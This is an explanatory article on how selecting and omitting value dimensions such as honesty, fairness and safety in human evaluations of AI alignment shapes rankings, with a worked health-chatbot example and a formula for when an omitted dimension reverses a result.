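# How the choice of value dimensions in human evaluations of AI alignment affects reported results

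## What a value dimension is and how ratings become a reported result

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves in ways that people value. Most such tests today concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, researchers run them to compare training methods, and customers and governments read the results. No test covers everything people care about, so designers pick some qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, and leave out others, such as fairness or respect for privacy. That choice can change which of two systems looks better, and it limits what anyone can claim about the one that does.

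A *value dimension* is a named quality on which an evaluator judges a system's behaviour. *Selection* is deciding which value dimensions to measure, combine or report. An *omitted dimension* is one that is relevant to the evaluator's claim but that the evaluator leaves unmeasured or unreported. If an evaluator claims only that a model answers tax questions accurately, for example, the model's warmth is not an omitted dimension.

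### Lists of values

The list that AI developers know best is helpful, honest and harmless. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic defined an AI as aligned if it meets these three criteria. They chose the words partly because they are "simple and memorable". Each word is broad. Honesty, in their notes, includes giving accurate information, being right 80 per cent of the time when claiming 80 per cent confidence, and being truthful about one's own abilities. Harmlessness includes avoiding discrimination and refusing to help build a bomb, which another evaluator might list separately as fairness and safety. Askell and colleagues conceded that the criteria are ambiguous and sometimes conflict. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the definitions as loose and calls for more work on whether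 the three criteria are sufficient.

Psychologists use longer lists of values. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz names ten that people in virtually all cultures recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He measured them with a questionnaire of 56 narrower items, later 57. Universalism has eight items, including "equality", and hedonism has three. A person's score on each value is the average of their ratings of its items. Researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought the questionnaire lacked, but no eleventh basic value emerged. The number ten is still partly a convention. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes the values as a continuous circle that researchers can divide into as many categories as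 they find useful, and gives versions with four, ten and nineteen.

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede compared countries instead of individuals. Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* scores societies from roughly 0 to 100 on individualism, power distance (how far less powerful people accept inequality), masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. The last two came later, from different studies. The page describes dimensions as "imagined, not 'out there'", so other studies can find more.

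Schwartz and Hofstede created their categories to describe people and societies. The categories become value dimensions only when an evaluator uses them to judge an AI system, and a list that describes people and societies well may omit values that matter for that task.

### From claim to headline

The HUMAINE project is an example of how a list of value dimensions becomes a published ranking. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports the project's comparison of 28 large language models, based on the preferences of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. The authors work at Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants. HUMAINE tests user preference more than alignment, but one of its dimensions covers trust, ethics and safety, and the project is unusually well documented.

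They wanted to show which models people prefer in ordinary use, for each quality and each group of people. To draw up a list of qualities, they ran a pilot in which 514 Americans used a different model for each of six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals or following up a job application. Participants scored the models on 30 items, including accuracy, transparency, ethical alignment, and bias and stereotypes. Honesty shared an item with empathy and fairness.

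Selection came next. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose scores rise and fall together. Some qualities that they had expected to be distinct turned out to be inseparable: task effectiveness and reasoning had an estimated correlation of 1.006, when a real correlation cannot exceed 1. They settled on four dimensions:

- Core Task Performance & Reasoning
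- Communication Style & Presentation
- Interaction Fluidity & Adaptiveness
- Trust, Ethics & Safety

This is a defensible way to shorten a list, though it depends on the pilot's tasks. A model has few chances to be fair but dishonest when it suggests meal plans or gifts, so fairness and honesty may correlate on those tasks but not on others.

Raters give *per-dimension ratings* on the four dimensions, stating a separate preference for each named quality. Petrova and colleagues added a fifth question, Overall Winner, which asks for an *overall judgement*, a single preference with no instruction about which qualities to base it on.

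The wording of the questions also limited what raters could report. The Trust, Ethics & Safety question covered reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety together, and raters could answer only model A, model B or a tie. A rater who found A more transparent and B safer could not record both judgments. None of the 30 pilot items had "safety" in its name.

Raters picked their own topics and exchanged at least three rounds of messages with two anonymous models, which received identical messages. About 72 per cent of the conversations were requests for information, with health, sport, technology and cooking among the commonest subjects. A formula then turned the choices into scores. If η is model A's estimated advantage over model B, and ν reflects how readily people declare a tie on that dimension, then

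P(A wins) = exp(η) / (exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν)

and the probability of a tie is ν over the same denominator. A win earns one point and a tie half a point. A model's score is the sum of its expected points against the 27 others, after an adjustment to census figures.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6 per cent probability of being the top model. This headline result uses only the Overall Winner question. The paper also ranks the models on the four named dimensions, and these rankings differ. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, is in the group just behind the top two overall and second on fluidity, but seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust, ethics and safety.

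Other evaluators combine the dimensions arithmetically into a *composite score*, in which each dimension has a *weight*, its share of the total. HUMAINE's raters combined the dimensions in their heads, and readers cannot tell from the single answer what weights they used.

### Where a dimension can drop out

A dimension can disappear at four points on the way to a reported result. The evaluator may never list it, may list it but not measure it, may measure it but give it little weight, or may measure it but leave it out of the report.

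A missing value dimension is hard to notice because nothing in the reported result shows that it was left out. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) took 56 values from Schwartz and had 112 people in seven countries rate, from −2 to 2, whether an AI assistant should align with each. It then gave the same statements to five language models and compared their answers with the participants'. The best model reached an F1 score, a measure of agreement on yes-or-no labels, of 0.529 out of 1. But in open-ended answers the participants also named human oversight and transparency as priorities, and neither is among the 56 values. Schwartz's list describes principles that guide human lives, and few people need one about staying under human oversight. The F1 score therefore doesn't reflect how well the models did on oversight or transparency.

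Honesty has been on the standard list of value dimensions since 2021, but human evaluations can still fail to measure it separately. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) aimed to develop techniques for training helpful, honest and harmless systems. They collected human comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, but none for honesty alone, because they thought other methods might teach honesty better than human feedback. Raters in the helpfulness task did pick the "more helpful and honest" answer, so those comparisons mix the two dimensions. The researchers measured honesty separately with a multiple-choice test. One of the paper's headings still refers to "Alignment with Human Values", which is a broader claim than the human comparisons can support.

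A dimension can have little influence on a ranking even when it carries the same weight as the others. In HUMAINE, raters declared a tie 65 per cent of the time on Trust, Ethics & Safety, against 17 to 20 per cent on communication style. If the dimensions were averaged equally and a tie counted as half a point, a 20 per cent tie rate would allow scores from 0.10 points per opponent, for a model that lost every decided comparison, to 0.90, for one that won them all. At 65 per cent, the range would shrink to between 0.325 and 0.675. Trust scores would therefore vary less, and the other dimensions would determine most of the ranking.

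Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, left some of the dimensions they measured out of a main result, though theirs is a mild case. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They reported how ratings on all five varied between groups of people, but their experiments in training models on these ratings focus on toxicity and emotional awareness. They state this openly and explain that the two capture complementary safety concerns. Still, a drop in toxicity is no evidence that the models became less biased or stayed helpful, because an answer can rate well on one dimension and poorly on another. For example, 33.5 per cent of the answers that people rated as emotionally aware were also rated as stereotypically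 biased.

### People, model judges and multiple-choice tests

Evidence about alignment comes from three kinds of scoring, and a word like "honest" can mean something different in each.

Human ratings depend heavily on how raters interpret the name of a value dimension. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

A model judge is a language model that scores another model's output according to written instructions. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that classifies an assistant's account of its goals as aligned, benign and human-like, or misaligned. The standard is helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, but the judge gives a single label, which does not show which of these three values a failing answer violated. Model judges are cheap and fast, but they do not simply reproduce human opinion.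 Petrova and colleagues cite findings that people favour answers that share their stance and are less sensitive to errors, while advanced models put more emphasis on correctness and harmlessness. Their own study used a model judge only to describe the conversations afterwards, not for ranking.

An *alignment benchmark* is a fixed set of prompts and scoring rules for comparing systems on behaviour people value. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a program can check the model's answers against a key without a judge. The benchmark's questions then define the dimension. TruthfulQA, which Bai and colleagues used to test honesty, checks whether a model chooses true answers over popular falsehoods. A model could do well on it and still exaggerate its own abilities, though Askell and colleagues considered candour about them crucial to honesty.

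### What a score measures

Honesty has no unit and cannot be measured directly. *Challenges in Survey Research* (2019) makes the same point about motivation in psychology, which researchers have to measure indirectly. An abstract quality like honesty or motivation is called a *construct*, and an evaluation produces a score that is meant to measure it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the score actually measures the construct.

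In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) divide the design of an evaluation into four choices: a construct, the population it refers to, an observable that stands in for the construct, and a metric. They argue that a weakness in any of these can invalidate a score that looks precise. They surveyed 70 works related to pluralistic alignment, the attempt to have models represent differences in what people want instead of one averaged preference, but the scheme suits other evaluations too.

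For example, HUMAINE's least decisive dimension treats trustworthiness, ethics and safety as a single construct. The population is American and British adults, the observable is a rater's choice between two models after a chat on a topic the rater picked, and the metric is expected points. The observable is probably the weak point. Neither model has much opportunity to be unsafe in a conversation about football, and Petrova and colleagues suggest that such chats do not consistently bring these qualities out. They also allow that the models may have become about equally safe. The ties alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

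Selecting value dimensions mainly affects the choice of construct. The relevant part of validity is content validity, which *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) defines as how far an instrument represents all facets of a concept. An evaluation of "alignment" that measures only helpfulness has poor content validity, even if its population, observable and metric are well chosen. Its designer can add the missing facets or narrow the claim about what it measures. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) narrows the claim for PRS, its score for how models handle disagreement in conversation. The paper says that PRS captures whether disagreement stays visible and whether a model changes its answer because of reasons or because of pressure, but that a system can score high while offering only a limited set of perspectives.

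### Choosing dimensions and choosing raters

Who does the rating also affects the result. Ali and colleagues showed all participants answers from the same pool. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. In HUMAINE, Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Wu and Bodhwani treat whose preferences count as a separate layer of any claim about alignment, and there is a large literature on that question.

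An evaluator can choose the raters and the value dimensions separately, but the effects of the two choices interact. In the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, the rater's gender made a statistically significant difference on toxicity and stereotypical bias but not on helpfulness, sensitivity or emotional awareness. An evaluator who had measured only the last three would have found no significant difference between men's and women's ratings.

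## Listing the values at stake and choosing which to measure

Before choosing value dimensions, an evaluator has to decide what the results are supposed to show. Suppose a company wants to say that its new chatbot is "more honest in medical advice" than its old one. The list of values can be short, but one item is probably too few, because honesty in medicine includes giving true information, admitting doubt, and being open about what a chatbot cannot do, such as feel a lump. The list can leave out warmth, because a chatbot can be more honest without being warmer. If the company instead wants to say that the chatbot is "aligned with human values", the list has to include warmth, along with fairness, privacy, respect for people's choices and many other values.

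To decide whether a value belongs on the list, an evaluator can imagine a system that does badly on it and well on everything else. If the evaluation's claim could still be true of that system, the evaluator can leave the value out. Otherwise, leaving it out creates an omitted dimension. A chatbot that gives candid medical advice but leaks its users' records could still be "more honest in medical advice", but few people would call it aligned with human values. An evaluator who claims that a system is aligned with human values can hardly leave out any widely held value, which is a good reason to make a narrower claim.

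### Broad or specific, defined or left open

The word "alignment" is little help to an evaluator listing the values at stake. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare it to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a word that very different groups can rally behind because nobody has fixed its meaning. People who collect ratings have to ask about something more definite, and Kirk and colleagues divide the task of defining it into two decisions.

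One decision is how selective to be. A *broad* design asks which answer is better, or how good an answer is, while a *specific* design names the qualities to judge. The other decision is who settles what the words mean. In a *prescriptive* design the designer writes detailed definitions and expects raters to follow them. In a *descriptive* design raters apply their own understanding. Kirk and colleagues found published datasets for all four combinations:

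| | Broad | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive** | OpenAI's summarisation data: labellers said which summary was best, after reading a detailed account of what a good summary does | OpenAI's WebGPT, a model for answering factual questions: contractors judged helpfulness, with a video and detailed instructions |
| **Descriptive** | LMSYS-Chat-1M: internet users said which of two models' answers was better, with no guidance | Anthropic's red-teaming data: people who tried to provoke harmful answers compared them for harm, with no definition of "harmful" |

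The question that raters see does not always show which values the researchers chose to measure. When OpenAI's researchers collected ratings of book summaries, they described their target as "quality", but their guidelines specified coverage, coherence and abstraction, and included a preference for the present tense. Kirk and colleagues class this dataset as broad and call it an edge case. Anyone judging such an evaluation has to read the rater guidelines to find out which dimensions it measured.

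The choice of definitions also affects what a disagreement between raters means. In a prescriptive design, disagreement is an error that the designer tries to reduce with clearer instructions or a majority vote, whereas in a descriptive design it may be the main finding. Kirk and colleagues ask designers to state which view they take, because some take both. For example, one OpenAI paper describes evaluating summaries as subjective but treats disagreement as noise on the same page. Detailed definitions do not guarantee agreement. Researchers at Baidu gave annotators precise definitions of coherence, informativeness, safety and engagingness for rating a chatbot, and agreement was still low.

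Kirk and colleagues give three questions for choosing between broad and specific dimensions:

- How well can the designer define the aim? A broad question can bring up important behaviour that nobody thought to list. A specific one captures more reliably what the designer already knows to be important.
- How well can the designer foresee how people will use the model? It is easier to name the relevant qualities for a tool that only summarises fiction than for a general assistant.
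- How well can the designer tell what the task requires? If nobody can reliably outline or check the dimensions, they recommend going broad.

Asking raters about specific dimensions may draw attention away from others that are just as important. Broad questions don't capture the reasons behind a preference, and raters may fall back on shortcuts such as choosing the longer answer.

The advice to ask a broad question when uncertain makes more sense for exploring than for supporting a claim, because the answers to a broad question, such as HUMAINE's Overall Winner question, don't show which values the raters had in mind. Researchers who want to claim that a model is honest when it gives medical advice therefore need to ask specifically about honesty in the main study. They can still ask a broad question in a pilot and have raters explain their choices, to find values missing from the list.

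People can agree to measure a value such as fairness and still disagree about what counts as fair. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, argue that values are *situated*, meaning that how people interpret a value, what it takes to live up to it, and how it ranks against other values all depend on the situation. On one view of fairness, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the best distribution is the one that leaves the worst-off people as well off as possible, while on another, which goes back to Aristotle, fairness means treating like cases alike. Even people who share Rawls's view would worry most about different errors in different systems. In lending, the error would be approving loans that people cannot repay, and in diagnosis, it would be telling a sick person that nothing is wrong.

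Arzberger and colleagues suspect that nobody can define a value universally before encountering the situation where it applies. Evaluators still have to write definitions in advance. A workable compromise is to define each dimension separately for each kind of scenario in the test, and to reconsider the whole list when the system is put to a new use.

### What existing work leaves out

Many researchers who study value alignment do not define values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and answered a fixed set of questions about each. By their count, 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, yet 90 per cent treated values as measurable. If both figures are right, at least 69 per cent treated values as measurable without saying what they are. They also counted 82 per cent that used preferences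 in place of values. Typically, a person or another model picks the better of two answers, and the researchers treat the pick as evidence of what people value.

The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the annotators often disagreed. Smart and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck. If *p* is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

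κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On whether a paper defines value, the annotators agreed 75.1 per cent of the time, with a kappa of only 0.221. On whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles, they agreed 85.5 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.467. Kappa can be low when nearly all the answers are the same, and an alternative measure that corrects for this gives a more respectable 0.501 on definitions. But the paper's text puts average agreement at around 85 per cent, while the fifteen questions in its own table average about 70. On whether papers treat values as fixed or changing, annotators agreed only 51 per cent of the time. "Most papers do not define values" is a safe reading of the results, and "79 per cent" is more precise than the annotation allows.

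The sample also favours one kind of research. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, collected 576 that cite them, sorted these by citation count and kept 94 that dealt substantively with value alignment. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and in the fourth Askell and colleagues proposed the list "helpful, honest and harmless". It is therefore unsurprising that the papers citing them rely on preferences and that Smart and colleagues found this list to be dominant. Sorting by citations favours older and more popular work, and the sample stops in 2024. The review is good evidence about influential, mainstream work up to that year, and weaker evidence about other research.

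A review with a different sample, which did not start from papers about human feedback, reached a similar conclusion. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) analysed 172 papers, found by searching a database of academic publications up to November 2023 and following up references. It describes the definitions of value alignment in these papers as diverse and often shallow, and notes that some papers give none. It gives no percentages for these findings, and only one person coded the papers.

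Benchmarks are easier to check, because their scoring rules show what earns points. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, examined eleven, including TruthfulQA and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. They looked for eight qualities of an interaction:

- clarifying an unclear request
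- letting the user steer how the model works
- helping the user check the answer, which they call verification support
- keeping track of earlier turns
- maintaining a shared understanding
- sharing the work of correcting misunderstandings
- adapting to the individual user
- working within a realistic workflow

Two trained coders from outside the research team scored each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on each quality, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.85. All eleven benchmarks scored 0 on verification support, as did five added later. Including explanations or evidence in the answers would have been enough for a 1, even without testing whether they helped anyone. Only one of the sixteen scored above 0 on letting the user steer.

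Designers who start from realistic data still have to choose what to score, and some benchmarks leave out dimensions that their data could have supported. Chatbot Arena earned partial credit on four of the eight qualities, while Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, earned it on only one. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations, some of them several turns long, but scores only a single response.

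Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the eight qualities from research on how people interact with computers, and three of the qualities rest on their own earlier work. Their audit gives TruthfulQA no credit for testing truthfulness, because truthfulness is not among the eight. An audit based on honesty, fairness and privacy would rank the same benchmarks differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that their list is neither neutral nor exhaustive, and that a list from another research tradition would produce a different audit.

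This objection weakens their main finding less than their overall picture, because adding honesty or fairness to the list would not add any points to the verification column. The choice of list affects how large the gap in existing benchmarks looks and which gap gets attention. They also have some evidence that the missing quality matters. They gave three models various instructions and had coders rate 180 transcripts on the same scale. An instruction to help the user check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's average on verification support from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. Systems can therefore differ greatly on a quality that none of the sixteen benchmarks scores.

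### Ways of choosing

Poverty researchers have faced a very similar problem, arguing for decades about what counts as poverty besides a low income. In *Choosing Dimensions*, Sabina Alkire (2008) observed that researchers choose dimensions all the time but seldom explain why, so readers cannot tell whether a choice reflects convenience, habit or a claim about what people value. Alkire works within the capability approach, which judges social arrangements by how free people are to live in ways they value. She identified five methods that researchers use, often in combination: following existing data or convention, making assumptions, adopting a list that has public consensus, holding continuing discussions with the people concerned, and studying evidence about what people value. Alignment evaluators use versions of all five, and they can also choose dimensions by the severity of possible harm.

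*Convention* is the easiest method. An evaluator who reuses helpful, honest and harmless can compare results with years of earlier work. But the evaluator can do this without ever asking what people value. Alkire would choose dimensions from existing data alone only for a technical test, and gives the example of two economists who chose income and education from Brazilian data to try out a new poverty index and made no recommendations about Brazil. By the same reasoning, an evaluator can use the three standard values to test a new rating interface, but needs a further argument before using them to declare a model aligned.

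A conventional list may also look more widely agreed on than it is. The Sphere Project, a set of minimum standards for disaster relief, drew on the experience of many people and aid agencies. Alkire points out that this consensus included the people delivering aid but not the people receiving it. The list "helpful, honest and harmless" arose in a similar way, as a developer proposed it and other researchers adopted it.

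An evaluator can also start from an existing *theory*, such as Schwartz's account of basic values. Because the evaluator did not write the list, it is less likely to favour a particular system, and it may include values that engineers would overlook. But a theory can be wrong, or it may have been developed to explain a different subject. Schwartz's list, for example, leaves out human oversight of AI. Alkire recommends stating the assumption so that others can criticise it. The creators of the Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries, openly stated their assumption that people everywhere value survival, income and basic education, and critics responded with improvements.

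The philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen disagree about how firmly to hold to a theory's list. Nussbaum defends a definite list of central capabilities. Without one, she argues, the approach is too vague to criticise injustice, because some freedoms are trivial and some are bad. Sen accepts lists but opposes "one fixed and final list", because theorists would then be overriding public discussion and because the right list depends on its purpose. Alkire also opposes a single list, but complains that Sen gives researchers no systematic guidance.

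Both arguments also apply to AI. A fixed list stops a developer from dropping fairness in a year when its model does badly on it. A flexible list lets the evaluator of a medical chatbot ask about urgent referrals, which no general list of values would mention. An evaluator can get most of both benefits by drawing up a new list for each claim and committing to it before seeing any results.

*Statistical grouping* of pilot ratings, the method behind HUMAINE's four dimensions, is good at finding duplicates. If raters cannot tell "clear" from "well organised", asking about both wastes their time. But the method is a poor guide to which values are important, and the groups it finds depend on the pilot's tasks. It also cannot discover a value that nobody put in the questionnaire. Alkire's reservation about relying on evidence from surveys and behaviour applies here too: the people who supply the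 data are studied but have no chance to challenge the conclusions.

*Consultation* lets participants name values that the designer missed, hear one another's reasons and change their minds. Alkire considers this the ideal way to choose in principle, but it is slow. SUNGI, a Pakistani development organisation, spent six to twelve months building a partnership with each village before agreeing on a plan. Powerful locals can also dominate the meetings, people may hide their views where trust is low, and two groups may produce lists that nobody can compare. The work can fill a paper of its own, as in *What is a good life?* (Greco, Skordis-Worrall and colleagues, 2015), which selects capabilities for a measure of women's quality of life in rural Malawi. An evaluator with a few weeks can still hold several discussions with likely users, which is less than Alkire has in mind but much better than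 no consultation.

Choosing by *severity of possible harm* means giving priority to the dimensions where failure would hurt people most. Sen similarly thinks that researchers studying extreme poverty can often concentrate on a few basics, such as nourishment, shelter and escaping an early death. This method includes values that are rarely at stake, which the other methods may miss. But severity is a judgement, and safety specialists may see physical injury more readily than humiliation or lost independence. Severe failures are also hard to observe. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 ordinary conversations, there is about a 61 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 500) that a sample of 500 will contain no example. Listing a severe harm therefore achieves little unless the evaluator also writes prompts designed to provoke it.

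These methods have different weaknesses, and none is good enough alone. A sensible order is to collect candidate values from theory, convention and consultation, then reserve places on the list for severe harms, and then use pilot ratings only to merge values that raters cannot distinguish.

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns has proposed rules for documenting the result, which Alkire sets out as four procedures. Researchers should state and defend their list, and explain and defend the method that produced it. They should draw up the list in at least two stages, starting with an ideal list that ignores practical limits and then cutting it to what they can measure. The ideal list should leave out nothing important. The two stages are the most useful part for an AI evaluator, who may never notice that privacy was relevant if they start with what is measurable. With an ideal list, they have to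 cross privacy out to exclude it, and can record why.

*Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (Robeyns, 2017) adds that the right method depends on the purpose of the exercise and on its constraints, including time, money and what researchers can reasonably ask people. Sometimes researchers can do no better than choose dimensions from an existing database. Even then, they can name the dimensions they would have liked to include and make an informed guess about how these would have changed the result. An evaluator who does this tells readers where the result is most likely to mislead them.

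### Breadth, fatigue and cost

Measuring every value would avoid the problems caused by leaving some out, but a long survey still needs enough participants and their sustained attention. Shen and colleagues came close to measuring them all with a 56-value survey, but they divided its 112 participants among seven countries and four scenarios. That left an average of four people for each combination of country and scenario, too few to conclude much about, for example, what Germans want from AI in healthcare. The researchers also included questions with a prescribed answer and discarded the responses of people who missed them, a common precaution in long surveys, where attention can wander.

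An extra dimension increases total rater time by a smaller percentage when raters spend longer reading. If three raters each read 400 conversations at three minutes per conversation, reading takes 60 hours. At 20 seconds per question, five dimensions add 33 hours and twelve add 80, for totals of 93 and 140 hours. Going from five dimensions to twelve therefore increases rater time by about half, although the number of ratings more than doubles. In 93 hours, the twelve-dimension study could cover only about 267 conversations, and its margins of error would be about 22 per cent wider.

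Fatigue is harder to quantify. A rater who reads 20 conversations answers 100 questions in the shorter study and 240 in the longer one, and a tired rater may start giving the same answer to every question, which would make the dimensions look more closely related than they are. The evaluator could split the twelve questions between two groups of raters, but each group has to read every conversation, which brings the total to 200 hours. Shuffling the questions adds no rating time and stops the last dimension on the form from always getting the least attention. In a pilot, the evaluator can also show raters the same conversation early and late in the session to see whether ratings become less consistent.

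These figures are a reason to measure only a few values in the main study, but the initial list of candidates can be longer because considering a value and crossing it out takes minutes.

### From twelve values to five: a health advice chatbot

Suppose a health service is choosing between two chatbots, A and B, to answer patients' questions about symptoms, medicines and when to see a doctor. It wants to know whether one gives patients safer, more honest advice and leaves them better able to decide for themselves. The evaluation can include only five rated dimensions. Its designer collects twelve candidates from the standard list, Schwartz's values, Vishwarupe and colleagues' audit, a panel of patients, and doctors' views about the worst possible failures.

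| Candidate | Source | Decision | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Standard list | Rate | False information would defeat the claim, however kindly the chatbot put it |
| Candour about doubt | Standard list | Rate | Patients find it hard to question a confident mistake |
| Urgent referral | Doctors | Rate | Missing a stroke or an overdose could kill someone |
| Verification support | Audit | Rate | Patients act on the advice at home, with nobody there to check it |
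| Respect for the patient's choices | Schwartz | Rate | Patients may reasonably weigh side effects differently from doctors |
| Fairness between patients | Schwartz | Leave out for now | Relevant, but it needs matched conversations with patients who differ in one respect, which the budget does not cover |
| Privacy | Patients | Test separately | A conversation does not show who stores or reads it, so security staff will inspect both systems |
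| Human oversight | Patients | Leave out | The same nurses would review either chatbot's conversations in the same way |
| Clarity | Patients | Test separately | A program can compare reading levels cheaply, though only roughly |
| Warmth | Patients | Leave out | Patients like it, but a brusque chatbot could still satisfy the claim |
| Respect for tradition and faith | Schwartz | Merge | Scenarios about fasting and blood transfusion will test it under respect for choices |
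| Protecting the environment | Schwartz | Leave out | It has no plausible bearing on the claim |

The reasons in the last column differ greatly in strength. Protecting the environment is irrelevant. Human oversight matters to patients, but it cannot favour either chatbot while the nurses do the same work for both. That reason would no longer hold if B's supplier gave nurses no way to see the conversations. Leaving out fairness is harder to justify, because a chatbot that gives safe advice to most patients but poor advice to one ethnic group does not give "patients" safer advice. Fairness is therefore an omitted dimension, and the evaluator left it out for lack of money.

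A designer could shorten the list by popular vote. Shen and colleagues, who included healthcare among their four scenarios, let participants mark any value as irrelevant and asked for their reasons. A health service could copy that form. The votes would help identify values that almost nobody connects with the service, but they would be a bad reason to delete a value that is vital to a few patients. Most patients might mark religious devotion as irrelevant, but it may matter more than anything else on the form to a patient who refuses blood products on religious grounds.

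The five remaining values still need definitions, which must vary with the question. If a patient has felt tired for two weeks, candour means admitting that there are many possible causes. If the patient asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, a vague answer is a fault. The designer therefore writes an example of a good and a bad answer for each type of scenario. Doctors rate accuracy and urgent referral, which patients cannot reliably judge, and patients rate the other three. For verification support, patients also try to check one statement using only what the chatbot gave them, because an answer full of references can look easy to check when it isn't.

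Urgent cases are rare in ordinary use, so the designer writes a set of them, including some in which the patient mentions the alarming symptom only in passing. The results will show how the chatbots handle urgent cases, but not how often such cases occur.

The designer also follows Robeyns's advice and records a guess about fairness. Suppose that in the pilot, A answered at once, while B first asked about age, pregnancy and other medicines. A might then serve patients with unusual circumstances worse than B does, and measuring fairness could narrow or reverse any lead A has. If A wins on all five measured dimensions, the health service can say that in the tested scenarios A gave more accurate and candid answers, handled urgent cases better, and did more to help patients check the advice and make their own choices. It cannot yet say that this holds for every group of patients, so any extra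 money should go first to measuring fairness.

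## How leaving out a dimension changes a comparison

In the health service example, measuring fairness could reverse a lead for chatbot A. Whether it does depends on how far ahead A is on the measured dimensions, how far behind it is on fairness, and how much weight fairness gets. A short formula relates these quantities and gives the gap on an unmeasured dimension needed to change the winner.

### The omission formula

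Suppose that raters score two other systems, also called A and B, from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and that the evaluator considers all five equally important. These ratings are invented:

| Dimension | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.4 | 4.0 | +0.4 |
| Clarity | 4.2 | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| Politeness | 4.3 | 4.0 | +0.3 |
| Honesty | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Fairness | 3.2 | 4.0 | −0.8 |
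| **Mean of the first three** | 4.30 | 4.00 | +0.30 |
| **Mean of all five** | 3.82 | 4.00 | −0.18 |

An evaluator who measures only helpfulness, clarity and politeness will report that A is better by 0.30 points, while one who measures all five dimensions will report that B is better by 0.18. Both have collected and averaged their ratings correctly. A *rank reversal* occurs when changing the dimensions or weights changes which of two systems scores higher.

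A composite score that is a weighted average splits neatly into a measured and an unmeasured part. Let W be the share of the total weight that the measured dimensions carry, which leaves 1 − W for the others. If M is a system's average on the measured dimensions and U is its average on the unmeasured ones, then

full score = W × M + (1 − W) × U

Subtracting B's full score from A's gives the difference between them. If m is A's lead on the measured dimensions and u is its lead on the unmeasured ones (negative if A is behind), then

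full difference = W × m + (1 − W) × u

In the example, W is 0.6, m is 0.30 and u is −0.90, so the full difference is 0.18 − 0.36 = −0.18, as in the table.

The ranking reverses if u has the opposite sign to m and is large enough to outweigh it:

|u| > W / (1 − W) × |m|

When W is 0.6, the multiplier W / (1 − W) is 1.5, so A's lead of 0.30 is outweighed if B is more than 0.45 points (1.5 × 0.30) ahead on honesty and fairness. B is 0.90 points ahead on them, so it scores higher overall.

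To reverse a result, the trailing system must lead on the missing dimensions by more than the measured lead times the ratio of measured to missing weight. That ratio is 1 when the measured dimensions carry half the weight, 4 when they carry four-fifths and 9 when they carry nine-tenths. If an evaluator measures nine of ten equally weighted dimensions and finds an average lead of 0.30, the trailing system is better overall only if it leads by more than 2.7 points on the tenth, where the largest possible difference is 4. If the average lead is only 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.45. The evaluator can calculate this threshold without measuring the missing dimension, and then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

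Recruiting more raters does not help. It narrows the margin of error around A's 4.30 but gives no information about A's honesty.

Averaging lets a good score on one dimension make up for a bad score on another. Someone who would refuse to use a dishonest system, however polite it was, should set a minimum score for honesty instead of averaging. The equal weights are also a choice, so a conclusion needs testing against other weights. For example, A would stay ahead if helpfulness, clarity and politeness together carried more than three-quarters of the weight, divided equally among them.

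### When an omission is harmless

If the system that leads on the measured dimensions also leads on the omitted one, adding that dimension does not change the ranking, whatever the weights. If the two systems score the same on the omitted dimension, adding it reduces the lead but still does not change the ranking. For example, if A and B had been equally honest and fair, A's average lead would have been 0.18 points across all five dimensions, compared with 0.30 across the other three. The health service left out human oversight for a similar reason.

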